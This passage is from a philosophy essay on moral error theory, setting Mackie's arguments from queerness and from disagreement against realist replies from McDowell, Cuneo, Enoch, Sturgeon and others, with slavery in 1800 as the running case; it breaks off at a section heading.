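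Michael Smith offered a compromise in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that someone who judges that she ought to do something is either moved to do it or practically irrational. Smith can therefore accept that a depressed woman may know she ought to visit her sick brother and feel no inclination to go, without saying that she is lying or has misunderstood the word "ought". He thinks that judging an act right is, roughly, believing that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. Someone who believes this but lacks the desire fails by her own standards, somewhat like a person who thinks all the evidence points to rain but still doesn't expect any.

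On Smith's view, the connection between judgement and motive is necessary but doesn't require any magnetic quality in the act. His view depends on a large assumption, that fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things done. If they would not, his analysis implies that there are no moral facts, as the error theory claims. The slave trader makes the assumption hard to accept, because he seems wicked but it is much less obvious that he has made a mistake in reasoning.

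Brink's answer requires a realist to give up less. A realist who accepts it must drop the naive view that seeing wrongness always moves a person, but can still hold that some acts really are wrong. It does not answer the objection about reasons, because we can still ask whether the trader has any reason to stop.

### Categorical reasons and their companions in guilt

Mackie's objection about reasons applies to categorical reasons. We do not withdraw "Don't murder children" when a murderer says he enjoys it, and Mackie thought moral claims involve instructions of this kind.

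Mackie did not object to every instruction that applies to people whatever they want. A chess player may not move a rook diagonally, however much he would like to. Mackie even thought it natural to say that a stranger's suffering gives me a reason to help, though I have no desire to help him. But he thought people can properly say this only because they share an institution, as chess players do, and that an institution consists of what people think, feel and do. Nobody is logically committed to joining one. Mackie rejected "requirements which simply are there, in the nature of things".

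In 1800, for example, a Quaker planter who held slaves was breaking the rules of his religious society, which had told its members to free their slaves. Mackie could say that, under Quaker rules, this planter had a reason to free his slaves. The naive realist thinks that every planter had a reason to do so, even if he rejected the Quakers' rules, and would have had it even if no society had ever condemned slavery.

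Calling such reasons weird isn't much of an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a better one, which starts from the general theory that all reasons for action ultimately depend on a person's ends. If that theory is true, a planter whose ends would not be served by freeing his slaves has no reason to free them. The error theorist still has to defend the theory, and many realists reject it.

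Mackie himself said that the best move for his opponents was to "look for companions in guilt". They should find something respectable that would have to go if his argument were sound. Cowie and Rowland, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on this strategy, describe Terence Cuneo's *The Normative Web* (2007) as a particularly influential development of one such argument. Cuneo's companion is the theory of knowledge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

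1. If there are no moral facts because nothing could give people categorical reasons, then there are no facts about what people have reason to believe either.
2. There are facts about what people have reason to believe.
3. So the objection to moral facts fails.

Reasons for belief look categorical. Suppose a planter who wants to believe that his slaves are content learns that six of them have run away. He now has a reason to give up the belief, even if he isn't interested in the truth. The second premise is also hard to deny, because if it were false, nobody would have a reason to believe anything, including error theory. Cuneo doubted that Mackie, who believed in argument, would have accepted this result.

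In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), Olson accepted that there are no categorical reasons of any kind, including reasons for belief. An error theorist can accept this and still say that his theory is true, because an argument with true premises and valid steps has a true conclusion whether or not anybody has a reason to believe it. So the position does not refute itself. But the error theorist can no longer say that people who reject his arguments ought to think again, if "ought" means more than that they would otherwise be breaking the ordinary rules of reasoning. Most people will find this hard to accept, and Cowie and Rowland note that Olson has not defended the same strategy in some of his later work.

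Christopher Cowie argued in 2014 that companions-in-guilt arguments are either unsound or redundant. Cuneo's second premise is in doubt unless he has a good argument that categorical reasons for belief exist. But such an argument would already show that categorical reasons are not too strange to exist, so the comparison with morality would add nothing. Louise Hanson replied that Cowie had not distinguished between metaphysical and dialectical versions of the strategy. Her distinction seems useful because, even if the comparison proves nothing new about what exists, it can show an error theorist that he already accepts something of the sort he calls impossible.

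Cowie's other objection, developed in a 2019 book, is that the two cases are not alike. When we say that six runaways are a reason to doubt that the slaves are content, we may mean only that the escapes are evidence against their being content. One fact making another unlikely is no stranger than one number being larger than another. A demand that the planter change his mind would be something further. If ordinary talk about evidence involves no such demand, an error theorist can reject categorical reasons for action and keep facts about evidence.

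This seems to me the more damaging reply, though it is not obviously right.

 We do criticise people who ignore overwhelming evidence, and we don't first ask whether they care about the truth.

Even if Cuneo's argument succeeds, a moral realist needs more. *The Argument from Queerness* points out that the only categorical requirements might be formal ones, such as keeping one's beliefs consistent. A perfectly consistent planter could satisfy those and keep his slaves. Joyce adds that the case for error theory never rested on reasons alone. According to Cowie and Rowland, he also relies on moral disagreement, the evolutionary origins of moral belief, and links between morality and free will that have no parallel in the theory of knowledge. Cuneo's argument is therefore best seen as defending the possibility that a reason can apply to people whatever they want, but it doesn't help to show that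 the planter had such a reason.

### McDowell's colours

McDowell thinks Mackie described moral experience correctly but misunderstood it. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), he agrees with Mackie that we experience value as something in the world that we are sensitive to. He complains that non-cognitivists who deny this have not looked carefully at moral experience and assume in advance that no fact could have a built-in connection with the will. Mackie rightly saw no good reason for that assumption, but McDowell thinks he gave a false picture of what a realist has to believe.

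This picture wrongly treats value like shape. Philosophers since John Locke have called shape a primary quality, because we can say what it is for a table to be square without mentioning how it looks to anyone. Colour is a secondary quality. A tomato's redness is its disposition to look red to people like us in suitable light. The tomato is still red in a dark cupboard, and anyone who thinks it is blue is mistaken. So we can explain a quality through human responses without making it a matter of opinion.

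It is hard to understand why value should have anything to do with what people want if it is like shape. But if value is like colour, its connection with our responses is part of what it is, and nothing further is needed to explain why it attracts us. McDowell writes that values are "not brutely there", meaning that they do not exist independently of our sensibility. On his view they still exist independently of any particular experience of them, as colours do.

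Simon Blackburn and Wright objected that the comparison with colours is strained, because nobody does anything wrong by failing to see red. McDowell had anticipated part of this objection. He held that a virtue merits the attitude we take to it, whereas a red thing merely causes a certain experience. Danger is similar to virtue in this respect. Many people are frightened of harmless spiders, which don't merit fear, and a colourless gas may merit fear even if nobody is afraid of it. He thinks a kind act likewise merits approval even if the people who see it are too cynical to approve.

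The idea of merit lets McDowell distinguish right responses from wrong ones, which the colour model alone does not do. But to say that an act merits condemnation is to say that there is good reason to condemn it, whatever people feel. Mackie directed his objection about categorical reasons at this kind of claim. The colour model helps McDowell explain how a real quality could involve our responses, but it does little to explain why a response should be required of us.

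In *Values vs. secondary qualities* (2006), Dan López de Sa raises a different problem. He argues that McDowell's reply either vindicates realism but fails to answer Mackie, or answers Mackie but puts realism at risk. The argument depends on whose responses count, a choice he explains in *The Case against Evaluative Realism* (2006) by comparing colour with humour.

Suppose our eyes changed so that tomatoes looked grey to everyone. Most people would say tomatoes were still red, because "red" is tied to how human eyes actually work now. Suppose instead that our sense of humour changed and *The Simpsons* no longer amused anybody. López de Sa thinks the programme would no longer be funny, because what is funny depends on whatever sense of humour people have at the time.

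If wrongness works like humour, it stays connected with people's motives, but slavery would not be wrong in a world where everyone had come to approve of it. Few realists could accept that. If wrongness works like colour, slavery would still be wrong in that world, but its wrongness would move nobody there. McDowell would then lose the necessary connection between value and motive that Mackie found so strange, and that a reply to Mackie was meant to make sense of.

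McDowell chooses the colour version and denies that he gives anything up by doing so. He argues that the people in the imagined world have lost the capacity to recognise values, so they are no counterexample to the claim that whoever recognises a value is moved by it. He says that doubting the reality of values because people might lack this capacity would be as odd as doubting the reality of colours because human beings might have lacked colour vision.

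This answers the charge as López de Sa states it, but it makes the link with motives less impressive. If someone looks at cruelty and feels nothing, McDowell can say that she has not recognised it. But he needs evidence for this other than her lack of feeling, or the claim that recognition always moves people becomes true by definition. Brink's slave trader is a hard case for him because, by every ordinary test, the trader knows that his trade is wrong.

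### Slavery on the colour model

On the colour model, "It was wrong to hold slaves in 1800" is true because slavery merited condemnation from anyone able to respond properly to it. The planters' approval did not make slavery right, just as a tomato does not become brown when a colour-blind man sees it as brown.

We can find out who sees colours properly by testing eyesight, and we can describe normal vision without first deciding which things are red. There is no comparable test for moral sensibility. Majority opinion would not serve as one. In Virginia in 1800, most people with any say in the matter tolerated slavery, while an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel organised a revolt near Richmond. A realist who follows McDowell will say that Gabriel saw slavery as it was and that the planters did not. The realist is surely right to prefer Gabriel's response, but he prefers it because he already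 thinks that slavery was wrong.

McDowell does not regard this circularity as a fault, because he never promised to define value in other terms. The colour model does not supply independent evidence for moral facts.

In *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, Elijah Millgram objects in verse to the comparison between values and colours. Anyone can change a thing's colour with a brush, because colour depends on how the thing affects observers at a distance, and a thin layer in between is enough to alter that. If values were like colours, something similar should work for them. Defenders of slavery tried something like it when they called slavery a "domestic institution", as though it were a kind of family life. The phrase may have changed how slavery struck people, but it did not make slavery any better. McDowell can reply that slavery did not merit the response people had to it under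 that disguise. But he then relies on merit again, at a point where the comparison with colour offers no guidance.

Whether McDowell counts as a realist depends on the definition. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, calls views of this type a "qualified realism". McDowell thinks slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it, which is most of what people want from stance-independence. But he also ties wrongness to the responses of people with the right sensibility, and Shafer-Landau's stricter definition excludes any appeal to such a hypothetical perspective.

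### Seeing that an act is wrong

The colour model also gives a more careful account of moral perception. A naive realist thinks that we see wrongness as it is in itself. A follower of McDowell can agree that we see wrongness but add that what we see depends partly on us, as it does with colour.

Werner clarifies the difference with a distinction from the philosopher Heather Logue. When you accurately perceive what Logue calls a Kantian property, what the experience is like depends mostly on features of you. With a Berkeleyan property, it depends mostly on the property itself. The naive view of moral perception treats wrongness as Berkeleyan. On McDowell's view, wrongness looks much more Kantian, since only someone with a certain upbringing and sensibility would experience it as he does.

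The case of John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", fits the second description better. He captained slave ships as a young man and said that he had felt no scruple about the trade at the time. In 1788 he published a pamphlet condemning it. He had been in the holds and seen the chains, so it would be hard to explain why he did not experience the trade as wrong then if that experience depended mainly on the wrongness in front of him. The same memories later horrified him, which a change in Newton can explain if the experience depends largely on the observer.

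But Mackie can also use that explanation. He can say that Newton's feelings changed and that Newton then mistook them for a quality of the trade. Prior beliefs can affect even ordinary perception. Grey pictures of bananas, for example, look slightly yellow to people who know what colour bananas are. Realists need a reason to think that Newton's new outlook helped him see the trade more accurately, as better light helps people see a colour, and did not just change how the trade looked to him.

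Moral experience cannot provide that reason. One passage that Werner quotes describes an obligation as appearing to us as an "objective" demand, independent of preference. Many people will recognise this description, but Mackie also accepted that morality appears this way. Describing the appearance accurately is therefore not evidence against his view that it is misleading.

### Why critics aim at the simple view

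*The Argument from Queerness* says that Mackie aimed at a very strong form of non-naturalism, which many of his critics would also reject. An error theorist has a good reason to start there, even though it can look unfair to attack Plato's magnetic Good when so few living realists believe in it. He is accusing ordinary people of a mistake, so he has to examine what they think. Similarly, an atheist who says that churchgoers are mistaken would not be impressed by a philosopher who uses the word "God" for the laws of physics.

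Mackie thought the mistake was very widespread. Prospect's *Ethics is invented, not encountered* reports that he found the claim to objectivity in Plato, Aristotle and Kant as well as in everyday moral talk. Hare also stresses that Mackie attributed it to ordinary people and not only to misguided philosophers. The evidence is the weak point. As Kalf notes, Mackie presented the claim as a result of conceptual analysis, which means that he reflected on what moral words mean and did not ask people.

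Critics also concentrate on the simple view for a second reason, which is that they think refined realists face an unattractive choice. If a refined realist says that the planter had a reason to free his slaves regardless of the planter's own desires, he keeps the authority that Mackie found incredible, and calling it "merit" does not make it more familiar. If he gives up that authority, his moral facts are easier to believe in but seem to lose what made them worth defending.

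Realists do have to choose between keeping this authority and giving it up, but neither option is hopeless. A realist who keeps it can deny that it is incredible by pointing to the authority of reasons for belief. One who gives it up can say that authority over everyone was never essential to wrongness. David Lewis thought there might be no fact about which of these uses of the word is correct. He wrote that Mackie is right, strictly speaking, because genuine values would have to meet an impossible condition. Speaking loosely, we can give the name to the best available candidate, even if it deserves the name imperfectly. Lewis preferred to speak loosely, and thought the choice "mainly a matter of temperament".

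In *The error in the error theory* (2008), Stephen Finlay, a former error theorist, agrees with Mackie and Joyce that nothing has absolute authority. But he denies that moral judgements presuppose such authority, because he does not think this presupposition best explains how people talk and argue. He thinks moral claims are relational. Roughly, an act is wrong in relation to some standard or end, even when the speaker does not mention one.

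Finlay also argues that moral claims could be true even if people did assume that morality has absolute authority. People once assumed that "up" was the same direction everywhere on Earth. They were wrong, but a man who said that his cat was up a tree was often right, because that depended only on where the cat was relative to the ground. If "wrong" works like "up", a false theory about moral authority does not make ordinary moral claims false.

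Joyce's objection was printed in 2011, but Finlay's reply is dated 2010 because it appeared online first. In *Errors upon Errors*, Finlay (2010) reports that Joyce accused him of misdescribing Joyce's position and called the relational account of morality implausible. Finlay replied that his own objection, once clarified, still stood.

Neither side has a decisive argument, since they disagree about which parts of moral thought are essential to it, and there is no agreed way of finding out. But Joyce's second complaint has some force in the case of slavery. An abolitionist who told a planter that slavery was wrong was not usually thinking of a standard that the planter was free to reject. Finlay can say that the abolitionist left the standard unmentioned to put pressure on the planter, and that what she said was true. But if the planter understood Finlay's theory, he could agree with her and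 reply that he had other ends.

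## From 1977: the argument from moral disagreement

Before his argument from strangeness, Mackie gave an older argument against objective values, that people disagree about right and wrong too much, and in the wrong way, to be reporting facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) attributes a version of it to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Mackie improves on this poor argument by asking what would explain the disagreement.

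### Codes and ways of life

Some societies require monogamy and others don't. Mackie thought that people mostly approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than living that way because they noticed it was right. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) reproduces the passage where he says this.

Mackie called this the argument from relativity. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, finds the label badly misleading, since Mackie was not defending relativism. Philosophers usually read him as making an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do:

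1. Moral codes vary a great deal between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. One explanation is that people's codes reflect the way they live. Another is that everyone perceives the same objective values, but most people perceive them very badly.
3. The first explanation is better.
4. So moral codes reflect ways of life and do not report objective values.

This fits the planters of 1800, who lived off slavery and mostly approved of it, better than it fits the Quakers. Many Philadelphia Quakers had owned slaves earlier in the century and gave them up after their society came to condemn slaveholding, so their way of life changed because their opinion did. Mackie claimed only that the causation runs mainly from way of life to opinion. He thought reformers usually extend rules they already accept, because they think consistency requires it.

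Even if the third step is right, it is hard to infer from it that there are no moral facts. A girl who grew up among those Quakers would condemn slavery because her elders taught her to, and she would believe that the Earth goes round the Sun for the same reason. That explanation doesn't show that either belief is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that Mackie's explanation can do without moral facts but doesn't rule them out.

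Mackie can claim only that variation in moral codes doesn't support realism, which is unsurprising. His argument is stronger if ways of life also explain agreement. Michael Smith, for example, has cited the modern consensus about slavery as a case of moral opinions converging. If people came to condemn slavery because fewer of them depended on it, realists can't use that consensus as evidence that people discovered a moral truth.

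Concluding that there are no moral facts is different from concluding that we don't know them. Realism doesn't imply that we have moral knowledge, so a realist could admit to having none, though Enoch thinks that moral facts beyond our reach would be "a very small comfort". If slavery was wrong in 1800 but nobody had any way of finding out, the realist would have no right to assert that it was wrong, even though the claim would be true.

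An anti-realist who wants the stronger conclusion also needs the premise that we could find out the moral facts if there were any. David Wiggins expressed this idea by saying that a truth will command convergence under favourable circumstances. If he is right, realists should expect people in favourable circumstances to tend to agree about morality, and we can ask whether they do.

### What the disagreement has to survive

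Enoch considers a crude argument that he says is common in classrooms: the ancient Greeks thought slavery was permissible and we think it isn't, so there is no truth about whether it is permissible. But the disagreement shows only that no truth about slavery has been universally accepted. The Greeks who approved of it may have been wrong. The argument would work with the added premise that neither they nor we are mistaken, and some people do say this about certain moral disputes when psychologists ask them. But that premise already assumes that realism is false.

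Another way to repair the argument is to say that moral truths, if there were any, would be self-evident in the strong sense that nobody who understood them could doubt them. Disagreement would then be impossible, but it plainly happens. This refutes a realist who thinks that wrongness is obvious to anyone who looks, but not Ross, who required maturity and attention as well as understanding.

So the anti-realist needs what philosophers call radical or fundamental disagreement, which would persist even if both sides knew all the relevant non-moral facts, reasoned well and were free of bias. Scientists disagree too, but Mackie attributed this to inadequate evidence. If two people had all the evidence about slavery and still disagreed about whether it was wrong, they could not settle the matter by looking for more.

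### An insult in a corridor

The best-known attempt to find such a case began with research on violence. White men in the American South commit more homicides than white men in the North, but the excess is in killings that arise from arguments, not in those committed during robberies and burglaries. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen traced this to a "culture of honor". Many settlers of the South came from herding regions on the fringes of Britain, where the law was weak and thieves could drive off a man's animals, so a man known to retaliate over small things was safer.

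Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues (1996), in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, tested whether the pattern persisted among students at the University of Michigan. Their first experiment had 83 white male participants, 42 from the North and 41 from the South, who thought the study was about judgement under time pressure. Each had to carry a questionnaire to a table at the end of a narrow hallway. As some of them walked back, an accomplice of the experimenters slammed a file drawer shut, bumped into them and called them an "asshole". The others walked back undisturbed. Two observers who seemed to be doing homework rated how angry or amused each insulted man looked. Afterwards all the participants did tasks that might reveal hostility, such as finishing a story in which a man tries to kiss another man's fiancée.

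Across three experiments, the insult had relatively little effect on northerners. Southerners were more likely to think that it had damaged their reputation as men, and they behaved more aggressively afterwards. In the second experiment, the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79 per cent in insulted southerners and 33 per cent in insulted northerners. Among men who were not insulted, it rose by 42 per cent in southerners and 39 per cent in northerners. Cohen (1998) notes that a southerner may be more polite than a northerner until someone insults him, so the difference was not just general rudeness.

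John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008, with justified caution, that this is a plausible case of moral disagreement that would survive ideal conditions. Neither side seems to lack information, since everyone knows what an insult is and what a punch does.

The survey evidence is more relevant to moral disagreement than the rise in cortisol, because someone from either region could feel furious and still think retaliation wrong, or be ashamed of the anger. Southern white men were no more willing than northerners to endorse violence in general, but they were more willing to approve of a man who punches a drunken stranger for bumping into him and his wife.

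Even the surveys do not separate moral disagreement from factual disagreement. The southerners in the experiments were more likely to believe that the insult had harmed their reputation, a belief about what other people will think. It may well be true in Alabama and false in Massachusetts. Both groups could agree that a man may use some force to prevent serious harm to himself, but disagree about how much harm an unanswered insult does. David Brink would add that nobody has shown the students would stand by their reactions after careful reflection. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) also disputes the theory that honour norms arose as a deterrent, which is important to Doris and Plakias's argument.

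A less famous study comes closer to testing whether people can disagree morally while agreeing on the facts. The philosopher Richard Brandt lived among the Hopi of Arizona and published his findings in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long. Hopi adults minded this less than Brandt did. He looked for a difference in belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but could not find one. He concluded that the difference lay in basic attitudes. Michele Moody-Adams has criticised his interpretation, and the study is only one observer's account of one people.

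### Norms in ninety societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a much larger survey, of 25,422 people in 90 societies. They rated how appropriate it is to do fifteen things, such as singing, kissing or arguing, in each of ten situations, such as a funeral, a library or a job interview, which makes 150 norms. In societies that give more weight to care and liberty than to loyalty, authority and purity, people were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour that has bad effects on others in a particular setting. In the 26 societies with figures from twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive, except for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

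Most of these are questions of manners, and a realist needn't think there are eternal truths about behaviour such as singing in libraries. The researchers also didn't check whether people had the same beliefs about consequences. But they did ask what someone who disapproved would object to, for instance that the behaviour was vulgar or inconsiderate. The answers followed a similar pattern in more and less individualistic societies. So people seem to see much the same faults in the behaviour but mind them to different degrees, which is some evidence that their values differ.

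Another part of the survey concerns morals more directly. It asked people to choose between, for example, causing someone pain and being disloyal to their own kin. Answers differed across societies even though the question fixed the main facts. However, two people may still imagine the pain and the kin differently.

The evidence of shared norms is about as good as the evidence of variation. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) used data from 25 populations to develop a questionnaire that could measure the same six concerns across cultures: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to contribution), loyalty, authority and purity. The concerns that mattered most varied from place to place.

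They also mention earlier research on Brahmins in India, who thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Westerners see nothing wrong with either. But the Brahmins believed that a death causes a kind of pollution, and a Westerner who believed that might make the same judgment. Cases like this suggest that some moral rules that look foreign to us come from concerns we share, combined with different beliefs about the world.

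People who share the same concerns can still reach different verdicts, though, as when two people care about both loyalty and pain but disagree whenever loyalty would cause pain. Agreement also doesn't prove realism, since people who have to live together will probably come to value some of the same things whether or not there are moral facts.

### What did defenders of slavery disagree about?

In 1784 and 1785, more than a thousand Virginians signed petitions against freeing slaves. They cited the Old Testament, which allows slaveholding. They said they had fought the Revolution to protect their property, and they predicted that emancipation would ruin white families and leave freed children and old people to starve. Jefferson wanted slavery to end, but he published his "suspicion" that black people had inferior minds, and he feared that the two races could not live together in freedom.

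Many of these are factual claims. Abolitionists disputed them, and the claim about minds was false. Realists who explain moral disagreement by factual error can say that much of the quarrel over slavery was about facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them think this is true of moral disagreement generally, and that people share fundamental principles more often than it seems.

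It is hard to believe that disagreement about nonmoral facts explains every moral disagreement. Enoch, though a realist, doubts that teaching a Nazi the physiology of pain would bring him into the human rights community. A planter who sold a woman's children usually knew that she would grieve. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, Charles Pinckney of South Carolina said that if slavery was wrong, the example of all the world justified it. No discovery about slaves would have answered him, because he and an abolitionist disagreed about the moral question of whether common practice can excuse such treatment. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation, likewise rejects the reply that, in the cases anti-realists cite, the parties really agree about values.

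Factual errors can be motivated too. In 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a free black astronomer, sent Jefferson an almanac he had calculated. Jefferson replied politely, but years later he told a friend that he suspected Banneker had had help. Jefferson owned slaves, so he had a motive to discount this evidence of black people's ability.

That points to self-interest, which Enoch thinks is a very powerful explanation. He says it would be surprising if the South had thought slavery wrong and the North had thought it unobjectionable. Self-interest also explains why people disagree less about mathematics, where little usually depends on whether a theorem is true. When people have a stake in a scientific question, as some creationists have in evolution, they disagree about that too. Self-interest also explains Mackie's observation that moral codes follow ways of life, because people would rather not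 learn that their way of life is monstrous.

Some planters did overcome their interests. Robert Carter of Virginia began freeing nearly five hundred slaves in 1791, despite his neighbours' protests. His case suits the realist, who can say that Carter saw past the self-interest that misled most of his class.

But calling the effect of self-interest "distorting" assumes that there was something to distort. An anti-realist can agree that planters approved of slavery because it paid, and that Philadelphians condemned it partly because they had little to lose by doing so, without adding moral facts to the explanation. Enoch accepts this. He is only defending realism against an objection, so his explanation has to be compatible with moral facts but need not require them. He adds that how good an explanation looks depends on what else we have reason to believe, so people who already have good grounds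 for realism will reasonably prefer his. This seems right, but it means that the argument from disagreement may still count against realism for someone who has no such grounds.

### Questions without an answer

A realist can also say that some moral questions have no determinate answer, because the words are vague or the values at stake are not comparable. For example, there may be a range of acceptable sums that Carter could have paid the people he freed for their years of work, and no fact that makes one of them the amount he owed. Slavery can still be definitely wrong, just as some men are definitely bald although there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins.

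This reply helps the realist less than it first appears to. If it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, then people who say it definitely is and people who say it definitely isn't are both mistaken. As Enoch notes, a realist who wanted to avoid attributing error to one side now has to attribute it to both. We might also expect good reasoners to notice that a question has no answer and stop arguing, yet the questions that divide them most don't look especially vague. The more disputes a realist explains in this way, the fewer moral truths are left. Nobody who defends the sentence about slavery in 1800 would want to explain the planters' dissent like this.

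### Philosophers disagree too

Disagreement among moral philosophers is the hardest to blame on ignorance or self-interest. They have studied one another's arguments for years and often have nothing to gain from the answer, yet utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes an act right. Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that people have pursued secular ethics for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement. Singh also concludes that long-standing disagreement among experts is not a problem for realism.

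Russ Shafer-Landau replies that philosophers disagree just as stubbornly about other philosophical questions. If intractable disagreement showed that a subject has no facts, there would be no fact about whether an action can be both free and determined, or about whether numbers exist. There would also be no fact about whether moral realism is true, so anti-realism would not be true either.

An anti-realist can look for a difference between the cases. William Alston suggested that philosophers who argue about when a belief is "justified" may be talking past each other, which is much less plausible for a planter and an abolitionist. But the view that lasting disagreement is enough by itself to rule out facts refutes itself. Enoch also notes that Mackie hesitated to attribute moral error to whole societies but readily attributed a metaphysical error to nearly everyone.

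The comparison is a better defence of moral facts than of moral knowledge. Perhaps there is a fact about free will, but philosophers are not entitled to be confident about what it is. If the same is true of ethics, we are not entitled to be confident about what we should do.

### Who could tell?

Enoch imagines two careful people who do the same long calculation and get different results. Neither is tired or drunk, and you can find no fault in how either worked. You would still conclude that at least one of them made a mistake, because you already think the calculation has only one correct answer. Enoch argues that a realist may likewise take a moral disagreement as evidence that someone is mistaken, even if nobody can yet say how.

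This is a good answer to the claim that some moral disputes involve no mistake on either side, but it doesn't show whether Joan or John is mistaken. Joan and John can check each other's working, but people who disagree about a basic moral principle often have no procedure that both accept.

In 2008, Sarah McGrath based a sceptical argument on moral disagreement. She holds that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that he is in error than that you are. She applies this to hotly contested questions such as capital punishment and eating meat. The argument doesn't extend to every moral claim. For example, hardly anyone denies that pain is bad, and McGrath doesn't count a lone dissenter as equally likely to be right. Her principle is itself controversial, so by its own standard we may not know that it is true.

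Many educated people in 1800 denied that slavery was wrong, but their disagreement may not have deprived an abolitionist of her knowledge that it was. Most of those who denied it in Virginia profited from slavery or lived among people who did, and she could cite this as a reason to distrust them without assuming that slavery was wrong. The enslaved also had an interest, but theirs was in not being property, and an impartial judge would hardly discount that as he would a wish for cheap labour.

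A different worry is harder for her to dismiss. If she had been born on a plantation and had formed her opinions in the same way, by trusting her elders and her sense of what was decent, she might easily have approved of slavery. Some philosophers think that a belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that the same method could not easily have led to a false one. If she did more than trust her elders, she can say so in reply, but the argument is hard to settle because it is difficult to say what counts as the same method.

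### Which realists are exposed

The argument from disagreement is most damaging to naive realism, whose fifth commitment is that every moral question has one answer, the same everywhere. Disagreement doesn't refute this commitment, but the refined realists' replies work partly by giving it up. They hold either that some moral questions have no answer or that different conditions make different practices right. For example, a realist could say that polygamy is acceptable in one society and not in another because the circumstances differ, while the underlying principles stay the same.

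The sixth commitment, that whoever disagrees is at fault, also does badly. Many people reject realism because they think it arrogant to tell another culture that it is mistaken. Enoch answers that arrogance may be a reason to keep quiet but is no evidence about what is true. He is right, but the naive realist still has no account of how a decent and attentive person could miss what she thinks is plain to see. Refined realists can keep a weaker version of this commitment, that when two people contradict each other, at least one is mistaken, and it may be oneself.

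Some refined views depend on agreement more than others. Smith's depends on it heavily, since his analysis requires fully rational people to want the same things done. If a man raised to defend his honour and a man raised to forgive would still want different things after perfect reflection, then on Smith's analysis there is no fact about which of them is right. The honour experiments cannot show that the two men would still differ, because nobody has observed fully rational people. But any good evidence of radical disagreement is evidence against Smith's view.

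Naturalists who identify wrongness with some natural property need not expect everyone to agree about it, but they must explain how people with very different moral codes can mean the same thing by "wrong". Non-naturalists such as Enoch depend least on agreement. They can say that slavery was wrong in 1800 even if a perfectly informed and clear-headed planter would never have admitted it. But the planter could likewise say that slavery was right even if the abolitionist would never admit it. Enoch acknowledges that realists who deny that moral truths are self-evident must explain in some other way how anyone knows them.

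## From 1985: moral facts as natural facts

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman asked whether anything we observe gives us evidence of moral facts. A physicist watching a cloud chamber, a box of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails, sees a trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." Her training helps explain why she thinks this, but the best explanation also includes the proton, which made the trail. A man who sees some youngsters burning a cat thinks it wrong. To explain his thought, we need to mention the fire, the cat and his upbringing. We don't seem to need the wrongness, since he would have thought the same even if nothing were really wrong.

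This is awkward for the naive realist, who thinks we detect wrongness as directly as we detect shape, and just as awkward for Moore and Ross, whose non-natural properties have no effects. In the 1980s a group of realists, several of whom worked or studied at Cornell University, replied that moral facts do help explain what we observe, because they are natural facts.

### Does depravity explain anything?

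Nicholas Sturgeon published the best-known reply, *Moral Explanations*, in 1985. He pointed out that people often cite moral facts to explain events, as when they say that Hitler ordered the extermination of the Jews because he was morally depraved. Sturgeon's test of such explanations is that if a supposed fact is irrelevant to why something happened, the thing would have happened even without it (lecture handout, MIT OpenCourseWare, *24.231 Ethics*, 2009).

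If Hitler had not been depraved, he would have lacked the racism, paranoia and self-importance behind his orders, and he would not have given them. If the youngsters had been doing nothing wrong, they would not have been burning the cat. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) gives the example of their petting it instead, in which case nobody would have condemned them. Both answers rely on supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect, so we cannot take away the wrongness and leave everything else in the scene unchanged.

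Harman could object that this changes too much. He might ask whether we would still have thought the youngsters' act wrong if they had done exactly what they did, but it had not been wrong. Sturgeon admits that we might have. But to imagine this, we have to suppose that our moral beliefs are wildly mistaken, and the same kind of supposition raises the same problem for the physicist. If her theory were wildly mistaken and protons did not make such trails, she would still think "There goes a proton" when she saw a trail.

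Sturgeon is right that this comparison puts ethics at no special disadvantage. But his test is too easy to pass, because it starts by assuming that there are moral facts. Suppose a villager in 1650 believes that only a witch would mutter curses over a neighbour's cattle. He can say that if Agnes had not been a witch, she would not have muttered curses, and nobody would have accused her. Her witchcraft passes the test even though there are no witches, because the test relies on the villager's background beliefs and cannot correct them. Sturgeon's own background belief, that only a depraved person would order the murder of millions, is far more plausible, but an error theorist rejects it too.

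Harman could also say that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain his orders without any mention of depravity. Naturalists have a good answer. A peg's squareness explains why it does not fit into a round hole. A physicist could explain the same thing by describing every molecule in the wood, but the squareness would still be relevant, because it consists in how the molecules are arranged. Similarly, if Hitler's depravity consisted in his hatred and his indifference to suffering, the two explanations of his orders do not compete. Moore could not give this answer, because he thought that moral properties were something beyond natural ones.

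Sturgeon also applied his test to slavery, arguing that the movement against it in the United States would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad. That is plausible, since a milder system would have caused less suffering and less outrage. But British ships had carried people across the Atlantic in chains for more than a century before a large campaign against the trade began in 1787. The trade had been terrible all that time, so its badness alone cannot explain why people turned against it when they did.

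### Water and H2O

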